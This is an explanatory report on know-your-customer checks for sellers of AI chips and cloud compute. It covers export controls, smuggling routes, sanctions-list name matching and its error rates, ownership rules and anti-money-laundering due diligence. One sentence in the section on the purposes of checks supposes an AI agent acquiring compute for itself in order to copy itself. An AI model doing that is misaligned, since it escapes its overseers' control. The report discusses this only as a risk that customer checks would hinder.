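# Risk indicators for customers of advanced computing power

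## What sellers of computing power look for in a customer, and why

Companies, universities and governments train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on advanced AI chips. To get this computing power, or compute, they either buy the chips, usually inside servers, or rent them by the hour from a cloud company. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China and some other countries, and officials and researchers increasingly expect sellers to find out who their customers are.

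A risk indicator, or red flag, is a feature of a customer or an order that makes misuse more likely and warrants further checks, but does not prove misuse by itself. The rules and proposals for compute rely mainly on three indicators: a link to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, and an unusually large request for compute.

"Know your customer" (KYC) is the practice of establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product, before and during the sale. Banks developed the practice, which now includes screening customers against sanctions lists. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend it to compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. At the time, no US rule required a cloud company to verify a customer's identity before letting it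 use advanced AI chips.

### The chain from chip maker to user

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, sells largely to server makers and distributors rather than to the chips' users. A server maker mounts the chips, often eight to a machine, and sells the servers directly or through resellers. The buyer may be a university or company with its own machine room, or a data center operator that rents the machines out. A cloud customer may in turn have customers of its own, as when a start-up rents a thousand chips and passes half of them on to another firm. The seller at each step has a chance to check the next buyer.

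Sellers at different points in the supply chain can learn different things about a customer. The chip maker knows its distributors well, but may know the eventual user only by name, if at all. A server maker or reseller sees the delivery address, the means of payment and whether the buyer wants installation and support. A data center operator knows which machines it houses and who leases them. The cloud company has the best view of actual use because it meters chip-hours for billing and so, as Egan and Heim point out, already knows how much compute each customer uses. It can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. But its records normally end with its own customer, so if that customer resells the compute, the cloud company has to ask who is buying it.

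Buyers can also choose which seller to approach. Liu, in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, described an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers for $120 million. Each contained eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules barred from sale to China. The company went to a chip broker in Malaysia rather than one of Nvidia's authorised distributors. Anyone dealing directly with the company would have noticed its location, the size of the order and the poor fit with its business, but a supplier further up the chain would have seen a Malaysian broker.

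Such detours are common in the smuggling trade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gathered press interviews with Chinese chip sellers and reports that most of them confirmed working with several distributors, using shell companies abroad and relying on simple tricks such as relabelling shipments as tea or toys (CNAS, 2025). The research group Epoch AI links the growth of smuggling partly to the controls themselves, since tightening them in October 2023 and April 2025 raised the incentive to get around them. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach Chinese users, for example via university purchases or transshipment through Southeast Asia.

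### What the checks are for

The first purpose is to keep compute away from the armed forces, intelligence services and weapons programmes of restricted states. In a May 2025 policy statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in arms-embargoed countries, including China (BIS, 2025). Renting chips raises the same concern as buying them, because a company in Shanghai can train a model on servers in Malaysia without any chips entering China. BIS (2026) said it issued its November 2026 rule on remote access to close off such arrangements.

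A civilian name on an order gives a seller little reassurance. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that studies illicit networks, covers Chinese universities that sought restricted chips. One had supplied a marine design institute ultimately owned by China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned defence manufacturer. Another, Minzu University of China, awarded a contract for a facial recognition server as part of a smart-classroom project. Neither fact establishes a military use for the chips, but both show why a seller might want to know what else a university does.

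The second purpose is to detect developers, in any country, who are building very capable models without any public authority knowing. Egan and Heim argue that future models could carry out automated cyberattacks, help non-experts design biological weapons, or act in unexpected ways that cause harm. Since training such a model takes an enormous amount of compute, the companies that rent out compute are well placed to notice who is attempting it. Egan and Heim also consider an AI agent that tries to acquire compute for itself, for instance to make copies of itself. Verifying that every customer is a real legal entity would make this harder.

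The two purposes require different signals. Checking nationality doesn't help a seller identify a reckless developer in California, and a seller that checks only size can't distinguish a weapons laboratory from a drug company.

### Why each indicator counts

A customer's links to a country help show who benefits from the computing power. The servers' location reveals little, because a parent company can direct its subsidiary and take home the model the subsidiary has trained. The US rules therefore take into account where the customer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, have their headquarters. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to examine any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries.

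The strictest chip rules apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. The State Department decides which countries are embargoed, and its list prevails if BIS's copy differs. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Somalia and the Central African Republic, which have almost no AI industry. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules usually name it separately, as "D:5 or Macau". Hong Kong counts as part of China for export control purposes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November rule.

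One red flag in BIS's general guidance is a new customer that shares senior managers or technical leaders with an organisation on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods. The customer may be the listed organisation operating under another name.

Unclear funding matters because the source of the money may show who the customer really is. A company register gives a name and perhaps a director, which are much easier to supply than tens of millions of dollars. Whoever provides that money generally expects to use the chips. If a firm with no revenue and no known investors orders servers worth $120 million, the source of funds (where the money for the purchase comes from) may lead to the beneficial owner (the real person who owns or controls the firm). BIS comes close to this reasoning in two of its general red flags: a customer with little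 or no business background, and a customer willing to pay cash for a very expensive item when the terms of sale call for financing. Many honest AI start-ups are also young, have almost no revenue and spend other people's money on compute, but they usually differ from a front company in having an investor whom the seller can identify.

A large request bears on how much harm is possible. More training compute typically yields a more capable model, and Egan and Heim consider a small number of chips in Chinese hands no strategic concern, since China would gain nothing over what it already has at home. A compute provider can estimate the scale of a job from its own billing records:

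total operations ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, the appliance company's 2,400 chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. A provider can compare this total with a legal threshold. But Egan and Heim think the government should revise any threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute.

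Size is the easiest of the three to measure but also the easiest to disguise, since a buyer can split one order among several sellers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate to counter evasion. Sellers also cannot infer intent from size. The largest customers of any cloud company are mostly well-known firms, and an order becomes suspicious mainly when it is large for that buyer. BIS's guidance gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

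### "Knowledge", red flags and self-blinding

Many US export rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, but a seller can have knowledge in the legal sense without having proof. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the export regulations, defines the term to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. BIS attaches no percentage to "high". An investigator may infer such awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them. The standard has been part of the export rules since 1996, according to a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, and US anti-bribery law has used the same standard since 1988 to cover companies that pay bribes through agents. Chip diversion, which means moving a chip or access to it to a user who is not allowed to have it, also often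 depends on intermediaries.

In its May 2025 statement, BIS applied the standard to AI training. A company may need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud company if it has "knowledge" that the cloud company will use them to train models for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applies to a chip owner who later transfers the chips for such training, and to any American who supports it.

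BIS's general "Know Your Customer" guidance sets out a procedure for sellers. A seller first checks the information it has received for red flags. If there are none, it may rely on what the customer has told it and has no general duty to investigate further. If there are some, it must inquire into the end use, the end user or the destination, and then reassess all the information it has. If the explanation is satisfactory, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should either refrain from the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application, and wait. The authorities may treat a seller that proceeds anyway as having had "knowledge".

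A rule of this kind gives sellers a reason to avoid hearing about concerns they would then have to resolve. BIS therefore forbids "self-blinding", which means cutting off information that would normally reach the firm. BIS gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the real end use. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. The law can also attribute to the firm whatever an employee knows, so managers cannot protect the firm by staying uninformed themselves.

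The ban only stops sellers from blocking information that arrives in the normal course of business, so a chip maker that sells through distributors may comply and still receive very little information about end users. BIS has narrowed this gap somewhat with a red flag for orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and it says that sellers of advanced computing items would typically know who that is. C4ADS still finds gaps in enforcement and asks for stronger and more consistent verification of intermediaries.

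### When a sale has to stop

An indicator is a reason for the seller to investigate further, whereas a prohibition rules out the sale. The same fact can be either, depending on the rule. Suppose that a company in Singapore wants to buy controlled chips and that a Chinese investor holds a tenth of its shares. The investor's stake is an indicator, so the seller should find out who controls the company and who will use the chips. If the inquiry shows that the company is a wholly owned subsidiary acting for a parent in Beijing, the seller may need a licence before it can deliver.

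Even then, the sale is not always barred. Kenyon (2026), in the newsletter *For Compliance Teams*, notes that the Commerce Department has licensed exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip but not the most advanced, case by case. Approvals for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 covered nearly 900,000 AI chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. Kenyon also cites a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most sensitive chips to companies that are American on paper but under Chinese control. A seller that checked only the customer's stated nationality would have turned away buyers who could have obtained a licence and accepted others who needed a closer look.

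### How to count a check's mistakes

A check can miss a bad customer or flag an honest one, which is called a false positive. The table gives invented figures for a provider with 1,000 customers, of whom 20 intend to divert or misuse the compute.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad customers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Honest customers | 45 | 935 | 980 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

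Sensitivity is the share of bad customers that the check flags, here 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged customers who are bad, here 15 of 60, or 25 per cent. The check clears more than 95 per cent of honest customers, yet three out of four flagged customers are honest, because there are far more honest customers than bad ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the provider does after a flag. If it telephones the customer and asks for documents, the 45 false positives take some time and cause some annoyance. If it refuses everyone it flags, it loses 45 honest customers to stop 15 bad ones.

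A provider can estimate its precision by following up on the customers it flags. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate, because the provider cannot tell the five bad customers in the "Not flagged" column from the 935 honest ones.

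## How banks screen customers against sanctions lists

Economic sanctions forbid firms to do business with particular people, companies and governments. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes the names of those under American sanctions. Its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), includes individuals, companies and ships. An American bank must freeze any of a listed party's property that it holds and may not provide services to that party. Britain, the European Union and the United Nations keep their own lists, so an international bank usually checks its customers against several.

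Sanctions law is stricter than the chip rules that depend on a seller's "knowledge". Under US sanctions, a bank can owe a civil penalty for serving a listed customer even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, who the customer was. Only a criminal conviction requires a wilful breach. OFAC considers the quality of a bank's controls when it sets a penalty, so a screening system has some value even when it misses a match. Because a missed match can bring a large fine and a false alert only takes some staff time, banks tune their systems to accept more false alerts in exchange for fewer missed matches.

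### From the list to the alert

A bank first loads the lists into its screening software and must update them whenever an authority adds or removes a name. An entry usually contains more than a name, and OFAC's may include aliases, nationality, date and place of birth, passport numbers, addresses and, for companies, registration numbers. Some of OFAC's data files also include names in non-Latin scripts. OFAC marks certain aliases as "weak", and a bank may choose to leave those out.

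The software compares the customer's name with every name and alias on the lists. It gives each pair a similarity score, typically from 0 to 100, and raises an alert if the score reaches a cut-off that the bank chooses. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a cut-off for its own search tool and told users to rely on their own assessment of risk. Exporters use similar software to check buyers. According to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, the vendor's documentation for one such product, most users set the cut-off at 80 per cent.

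Screening software can compute the score in several ways. Edit distance counts the letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into the other. The Jaro-Winkler method counts the letters that two names share in roughly the same positions and gives extra weight to matches at the beginning. Soundex compares how names sound. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, a free public search page, combines Jaro-Winkler with Soundex, and OFAC added another algorithm in 2021. OpenSanctions, which merges sanctions lists into one database, reverse-engineered the tool in 2026. According to OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, the tool takes the best score across every combination of names and aliases, so a listed person with many aliases produces more alerts.

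### A worked example: Zhang Wei

"Zhang Wei" has nine characters, counting the space, and "Zhang Wen" differs from it only in the last. A common formula based on edit distance is:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer name)

For this pair it gives 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. Suppose a person called Zhang Wei is on the list and customers with the following names apply for accounts.

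| Customer's name | Relation to the listed name | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Wei | A different person with the same name | 1.00 |
| Chang Wei | The same name in Wade-Giles, an older romanisation | 0.89 |
| Zhang Wen | A different name | 0.89 |
| Wang Wei | A different name | 0.78 |
| Zhang Min | A different name | 0.67 |
| Cheung Wai | The same name in a common Hong Kong spelling | 0.60 |
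| Wei Zhang | The same name in Western order | 0.11 |

With a cut-off of 0.95, the bank gets one alert, for someone who shares the listed person's name, and misses three other ways of writing that name. A cut-off of 0.85 catches Chang Wei but also flags Zhang Wen, and no cut-off can separate the two because their scores are identical. To catch Cheung Wai, the bank would have to lower the cut-off to 0.60, which would also flag Wang Wei, Zhang Min and many other people.

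The software can easily fix the reversed name by sorting the words alphabetically before comparing them. Changing the scoring method does not fix the other problems. Jaro-Winkler gives Zhang Wen about 0.96 and Chang Wei about 0.93 because it adds to the score when the opening letters match. With a cut-off of 0.95, the bank would flag Zhang Wen, which is the wrong name, and miss Chang Wei, which is the right one.

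Chinese names written in Latin letters are probably the hardest case, because they produce both false alerts and misses. They are short, so changing one or two letters often produces another real name, and they draw on few surnames. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 100 most common surnames cover around 87 per cent of the population, and that most people have no middle name to tell them apart. Pinyin, the standard romanisation in mainland China, also gives the same spelling to names written with different characters. In a collection of 65,241 Chinese physics papers, She and colleagues found 81,177 distinct author names in characters but only 68,601 in pinyin.

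*The most common Chinese names* (The China Project, 2020) reported from official figures that China's population register contained 294,282 people called Zhang Wei. If one of them were on a sanctions list, all the others would score 1.00 for name similarity, and raising the cut-off would not stop the bank from flagging them.

Screening can miss a listed person because the same name can have several spellings. In *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study*, Bai, Beckner and colleagues (2023) tried to find 509 Chinese immigrants in a commercial address database. For 364 (71 per cent), the first or last name had a different spelling in Wade-Giles. Only 64 people matched exactly on first name, last name, postcode and age group, whereas a statistical model that allowed for the other spellings linked about 196. Similar spellings can also cause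 false matches. In the study's example, the unrelated surnames Zhen and Zheng have a Jaro-Winkler similarity score above 0.9.

A test with other languages suggests how many listed people a bank might miss in this way. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) rewrote names from the UK and EU lists as they might appear in a Turkish bank. A common matching method with a cut-off of 85 found every exact name and 99 per cent of names with typing errors. It found 90.5 per cent of the Russian and other Cyrillic names in Turkish spelling, but only 69 per cent of the names of Arabic origin, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. People missed at this stage trigger no alert, so a reviewer never sees them.

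### Review, blocking and rescreening

After an alert, a reviewer has to decide whether the customer is the listed party. OFAC revised its advice on this in September 2026. The reviewer should first check which list produced the alert, because screening software often includes lists from other agencies, such as BIS's Entity List, and OFAC gives no guidance on those. The reviewer should then compare the whole entry with everything the bank knows about the customer. For the applicant called Zhang Wei, a different date of birth and passport number would normally rule out a match. If the bank has too little on file, it can ask for a birth certificate or, for a company, registration papers.

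Reviewers also need to understand naming conventions. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model for reviewing alerts. In one example, the customer is called Siti Aishah binti Hamid and the watchlist entry is for an Aishah Hamid. "Binti Hamid" means "daughter of Hamid", so the listed name could be a short form of the customer's. Both records give a birth date in May 1985, and the model reported a potential match.

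If the reviewer can reasonably rule out the match, the bank may go ahead. If several details agree and nothing contradicts them, the bank checks whether a licence or an exemption allows the business anyway. Where neither applies, it has to block or reject:

- Blocking means freezing the property. The bank puts the money into a separate account that earns interest, and nobody may withdraw it without OFAC's authorisation. This is the rule for parties on the SDN List.
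- Rejecting means refusing the transaction without holding on to the money, for example when a payment involves an embargoed country but no blocked person.

In both cases the bank has ten business days to report to OFAC. Firms with a likely match used to call OFAC's hotline for help, but OFAC now says it does not confirm matches or false positives, so the firm must decide.

Banks need to screen customers repeatedly because an authority may add a customer to a sanctions list after the bank has cleared them. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (2018), which supervises the city's banks, expects them to monitor and test their screening systems and lists regularly and often. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a bank that screened a payment before sending it. Britain then sanctioned the original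 sender, and the payment came back shortly afterwards. The bank did not screen it against the updated list, so it returned the money to the sender instead of freezing it. The FCA also reports that some customers move funds out of their accounts soon after a sanctions designation, so even a short delay in screening can matter.

### The 50 Percent Rule

A sanctioned person can easily set up a company that is not on any sanctions list. Under its 50 Percent Rule, OFAC therefore treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed. Since its *Revised Guidance on Entities* (2014), OFAC has added together the stakes of different blocked persons, so a company is blocked if two of them own 25 per cent each.

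Suppose a listed person owns 60 per cent of a holding company, Alpha, and Alpha owns 50 per cent of Beta, which wants to open an account. OFAC applies its ownership test at each link of the chain rather than multiplying the percentages. Blocked persons own at least half of Alpha, so Alpha counts as blocked. Alpha's entire 50 per cent stake in Beta then counts as blocked ownership, so Beta is blocked too, although the listed person's economic share of Beta is only 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5).

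If the same person instead owns 49 per cent of Alpha, and Alpha owns all of Beta, the person's economic share of Beta rises to 49 per cent, but neither company is blocked. Small stakes can also add up. If the person owned 60 per cent of Alpha, Alpha owned 40 per cent of Beta and another listed person owned 10 per cent of Beta directly, the stakes in Beta would total 50 per cent and Beta would be blocked.

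The rule covers Beta from the day it is registered, before any official has heard of it. But the bank has to find the owners' names itself before name matching can help. Liability does not depend on knowledge, so a bank can break the law by serving Beta even if the bank's software never raised an alert. The bank therefore has to record the owners at each level and screen them as well as the company.

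With a fixed threshold, owners also know how far they have to reduce their stake. OFAC has published guidance on "sham transactions", in which blocked persons appear to give up property but keep an interest in it through trusts, investment vehicles or other companies. In a commentary on the guidance, the law firm Davis Polk quotes OFAC as saying it has encountered "numerous instances" of this. OFAC's rule counts ownership but not control, so a company that a listed person merely directs is not automatically blocked. British rules also cover control, which closes that gap but makes the bank's job harder. The FCA found that some firms had trouble identifying owners higher up the chain and interpreting complex control relationships.

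### How many alerts are false

Most firms have very few sanctioned customers, if any. Of the British firms that told the FCA in 2024–25 that they screened customers repeatedly, 95 per cent had found no true match among their clients since 2022. At those firms, every customer alert in that period was either false or wrongly dismissed. With so few true matches, even a good matching system would have very low precision, although the figure does not show how many alerts there were.

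Three recent studies have measured false matches under controlled conditions. None used a bank's real alerts, and each measured something different.

Huyut's test had 12,200 invented customers, of whom 11,000 were honest. Name matching alone flagged about 135 honest customers per 1,000 screened. A simple rule that cleared anyone whose date of birth conflicted with the list reduced this to 24, without wrongly clearing anyone whose date was compatible with the list under the bank's policy. Both figures are higher than a bank should expect, since Huyut deliberately included many namesakes and people with similar names, but the reduction of more than 80 per cent still shows how much a second piece of information can help. Three language models produced between 0.6 and 17 false alerts per 1,000, but they also dismissed alerts on roughly 2 per cent of the listed people, often because they misread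 a small difference in dates or took a variant spelling for another name. Huyut would leave dates to a fixed rule and send every doubtful name to a human.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) uses 755,540 pairs of records that OpenSanctions had already labelled as the same party or different ones. On a sample of 8,000 pairs, the matching software that OpenSanctions had been using reached a sensitivity of 99.4 per cent and a precision of 84.5 per cent. More than three quarters of the pairs were true matches, which makes this precision look far better than anything a bank could achieve. The software wrongly matched about 62 per cent of the pairs that were different. With the same error rates and one true match per 1,000 pairs, precision would fall below 0.2 per cent.

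One pair in the data is two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The software gave them a score of 0.98, although they have different fathers and national identity numbers. The best language model that Smith and colleagues tested had a precision and sensitivity of about 99 per cent.

Two US Federal Reserve staff researchers, Allen and Hatfield (2025), compared language models with conventional matching in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with an identical version, an unrelated one, a harmless variation, and a deceptively similar but different one, making 2,756 comparisons per model. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited" but not "Haven Banking Co." The researchers tested large and small models from four developers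 against several conventional methods, with cut-offs between 80 and 95.

On average, the large models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than the best conventional method and found 11 per cent more true matches. The small models produced 80 per cent fewer false positives and also found 11 per cent more true matches. Raising the cut-off made the conventional methods more precise but sharply reduced the number of matches they found. It made little difference to the language models, because most of their scores were close to 0 or 100.

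The large language models were much slower than the conventional methods, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons instead of seven milliseconds. A combined system that sent only the uncertain pairs to a language model took 45 per cent less time than a language model alone and was just as accurate. Allen and Hatfield think slower processes, such as opening an account, could use language models more widely than payments can.

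The 92 per cent figure is a relative reduction on deliberately difficult cases, so it does not measure what share of a bank's alerts are false. The study also left out the hardest names, because it covered organisations but not individuals and all ten countries were Western. The most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The study therefore did not test how well the models could distinguish people with similar names, such as Zhang Wei and Zhang Wen.

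Most of the figures for real alerts come from companies that sell screening products. SentiLink's *What do M. Alvarez, J. Kim, and F. Mohamed have in common?* estimates that 98 to 99 per cent of alerts are false positives, based on a manual review of sampled alerts from older systems. SentiLink does describe a method, but it chose the sample and sells a competing product. Verifex's *How we built a sanctions screening API* gives 90 to 95 per cent without a source. It also attributes to the Federal Reserve a 98.95 per cent result for the model GPT-4o, which matches the result in Smith and colleagues' study. The vendors' estimates are plausible, given how few firms ever find a true match, but they are weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

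### Regulators' tests of banks' systems

A bank cannot easily count the listed customers it has missed, but a regulator can estimate a screening system's sensitivity by feeding it known sanctioned names. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) did this in a review of Hong Kong banks, which it described in a presentation (HKMA 2018). The testers first ran sanctioned names unchanged to see whether each bank's lists were complete, then ran altered versions to see whether the matching rules and cut-off still produced an alert. The HKMA published another review of screening systems in March 2026.

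The FCA has carried out similar tests in Britain. The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that systems identified the sanctioned party in 90 per cent of cases when the name was exact and in 75 per cent when it was a variant, such as a small change of spelling. The misses on exact names are more surprising, since no cut-off should exclude a perfect match. According to A-Team Insight, some systems left out one-word names and names containing digits, some could not hold long names, and in others a title such as "Dr" could lower the score. Some firms had to ask their software supplier why a name had not produced an alert.

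Some firms regularly recalibrated their own screening systems and retested them after changes to the lists or the software, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026). Others tested so little that they could not easily detect disguised or variant names, including names with non-Latin characters.

### What carries over to compute

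A seller of chips or computing time can use the same software with BIS's Entity List added. It can also review alerts more carefully than a bank can, because it usually has far fewer customers. Even at the rate in Huyut's test, 135 false alerts per 1,000, a cloud company with 1,000 business customers would have a manageable number to review. Companies have no date of birth, but a registration number can serve the same purpose. For a Chinese company, the seller should also ask for the registered name in characters, which avoids some of the confusion pinyin creates.

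Chip sellers can trace ownership as banks do, but they need to learn more from it. A bank wants to know whether blocked persons own half of a company. A chip seller also needs to know where the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and BIS has its own ownership tests for that. A bank or chip seller that checks only the first company in the ownership chain may miss a blocked owner or the ultimate parent.

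Rescreening is most useful to companies that rent out compute, because they can suspend a customer's account soon after BIS adds the customer to the Entity List. A chip seller can only cancel undelivered orders and refuse new ones.

The main limitation is that a list contains only parties that an authority has already identified. Someone who wants to divert chips can register a new company in Malaysia or Singapore with a local director, and the screening software will find no match. The ownership check will also find nothing if the registered shareholder is a stand-in for the real owner. Banks face the same problem with new shell companies and look for them partly through source-of-funds checks and suspicious activity reports. Once an authority lists the front company, rescreening will flag it, but by then its owners may be buying under another name.

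## How banks judge unexplained money and unusually large transactions

A newly registered shell company that is not on any sanctions list still needs a bank account and has to move money through it. Banks try to catch such customers with two practices that don't rely on a list of names. In customer due diligence, the bank finds out who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the account for. In transaction monitoring, the bank checks whether the customer's payments fit that information. Governments require both to fight money laundering, the practice of making the proceeds of crime look legitimate.

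Two of the three indicators for compute customers, unexplained money and unusually large transactions, come from these banking practices. A sanctions list cannot show whether a company could plausibly afford a purchase or whether a payment is large for that type of business. The third indicator, a link to a country of concern, comes from both sanctions and due diligence.

### From standard to enhanced checks

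The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard, which countries then write into their own laws. It adopted the current recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). The due diligence rule, set out on the *Recommendation 10* page of FATF's Caribbean counterpart (CFATF), requires a bank to carry out due diligence when it takes on a customer, when a one-off customer makes a transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, when the bank suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, or when it doubts the identity information it already holds.

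The bank identifies the customer and its beneficial owner and learns what the account is for. It must then keep checking that transactions fit what it knows about the customer's business and, where necessary, the source of funds. This duty already covers both compute indicators, because a payment can fail to fit due to its size or because nobody can explain where the money came from.

FATF gives examples of higher risk in three groups. The last column of the table adds a comparable feature of a compute customer.

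| Group | FATF's examples | Compute customer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Stand-in shareholders, ownership too complex for the business, heavy use of cash | A new reseller whose director appears to act for someone else |
| Country | Weak controls on money laundering, sanctions or embargoes, serious corruption | An ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Product, service or channel | Anonymous transactions, payments from unknown or unconnected third parties | A cloud account that an unrelated company pays for |

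None of these factors automatically makes a customer high-risk, and many banks combine them in a score. A bank might give three points for a high-risk country, two for stand-in shareholders and one for a customer it has never met in person, and begin enhanced due diligence at five. Enhanced due diligence means asking for more information about the customer, the source of funds and the reasons for particular transactions, getting a senior manager's approval and watching the account more closely. If the bank cannot complete its checks, it should refuse the business and consider reporting the customer.

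CFATF's *Recommendation 19* requires banks to apply enhanced checks to customers from any country for which FATF calls for such checks. FATF has done so for North Korea and Iran but not for China, the main target of BIS's chip rules. A compute provider that used a bank's list of high-risk countries would therefore miss China.

### Evidence of where the money came from

Banks distinguish the source of funds for a purchase from the source of wealth, which is how the customer became rich. A founder's wealth may come from selling an earlier company, while the funds for one purchase come from a bank loan.

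Suppose a two-year-old company wants to pay $20 million for servers. It could give the bank an investment agreement with a venture capital fund and an account statement showing the fund's payment. An older company might provide audited accounts showing enough profit, a loan agreement, or the contract for a building it sold. The bank checks that the amounts, dates and names match, and that the money came from an account in the investor's or lender's own name.

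Genuine documents sometimes don't fully explain where money came from. If the $20 million is a loan from a Hong Kong trading company, with no interest or repayment date, the bank knows the immediate source but not who is behind the lender or why the terms are so generous. It has to ask the lender's owners the same questions. FATF expects more effort where the risk is higher, but it does not specify how far back a bank must trace the money.

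Banks must keep any report they make to the authorities secret from the customer, which may make staff wary of asking questions. In September 2026 US regulators confirmed in writing that existing law lets a bank ask about the source of funds or the purpose of a transaction without breaching that secrecy, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

### Who owns the customer

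A 2016 rule requires US banks to identify every person who owns 25 per cent or more of a company that opens an account, plus one person who controls it. The ownership threshold is half the 50 per cent that OFAC uses for sanctions, and banks must identify the controller even if that person owns no part of the company. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, administers the rule and changed the surrounding requirements in 2026.

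In August FinCEN permanently exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to the government. Morrison Foerster notes that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, and only their non-American owners. Banks still have to ask who owns an American company, but they have no federal record to check the answer against. A chip seller dealing with a new Delaware company also lacks such a record.

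On 17 November FinCEN proposed three further changes, which WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out:

- Banks would no longer have to collect the owners' details again each time an existing company customer opens another account. FinCEN already allows this through a temporary exemption.
- Banks could ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it.
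- Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer number, which people without a Social Security number use, as a substitute for one.

The proposal is not yet in force, and FinCEN is taking comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. That is true if the owners stay the same, but a front company can change hands after it opens its first account. A bank that stops asking about ownership would have to notice the change through its monitoring.

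### When a transaction counts as large

The simplest test is a fixed sum. US banks must send FinCEN a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Anyone can apply such a rule, and it is the same for all customers. But the Treasury set the figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent every year since 2014. Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), citing GAO's findings, notes that the authorities looked at only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports between 2014 and 2023.

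Customers can also keep each transaction below a known threshold. For example, someone with $30,000 in cash can make four deposits of $7,500 on different days. This practice, called structuring, is itself a crime in the United States. Banks therefore add up a customer's cash transactions within each day and look for patterns over longer periods. In a 2018 survey, structuring accounted for 18 per cent of alerts at the large banks that recorded alerts by type.

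Raising the threshold would leave investigators with less information. A threshold of $72,880 would have removed most of the cash reports in cases handled by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The median amount on those reports was between $12,000 and about $12,500, according to the IRS (2026). The median is low partly because most cash reports concern small sums, so it does not prove that small sums are especially suspicious. FinCEN has also tried adjusting the threshold by place. Until March 2027, money transfer and similar firms in certain postcodes near the Mexican border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

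A bank can instead compare a payment with the customer's own history. One common measure is:

deviation = (payment − customer's average payment) ÷ standard deviation of the customer's payments

The standard deviation describes how much the payments usually vary. If a company's payments average $40,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, a payment of $100,000 is 6 standard deviations above the average, and a bank that raises an alert at 3 would flag it. The bank would rightly not flag the same payment from a large manufacturer.

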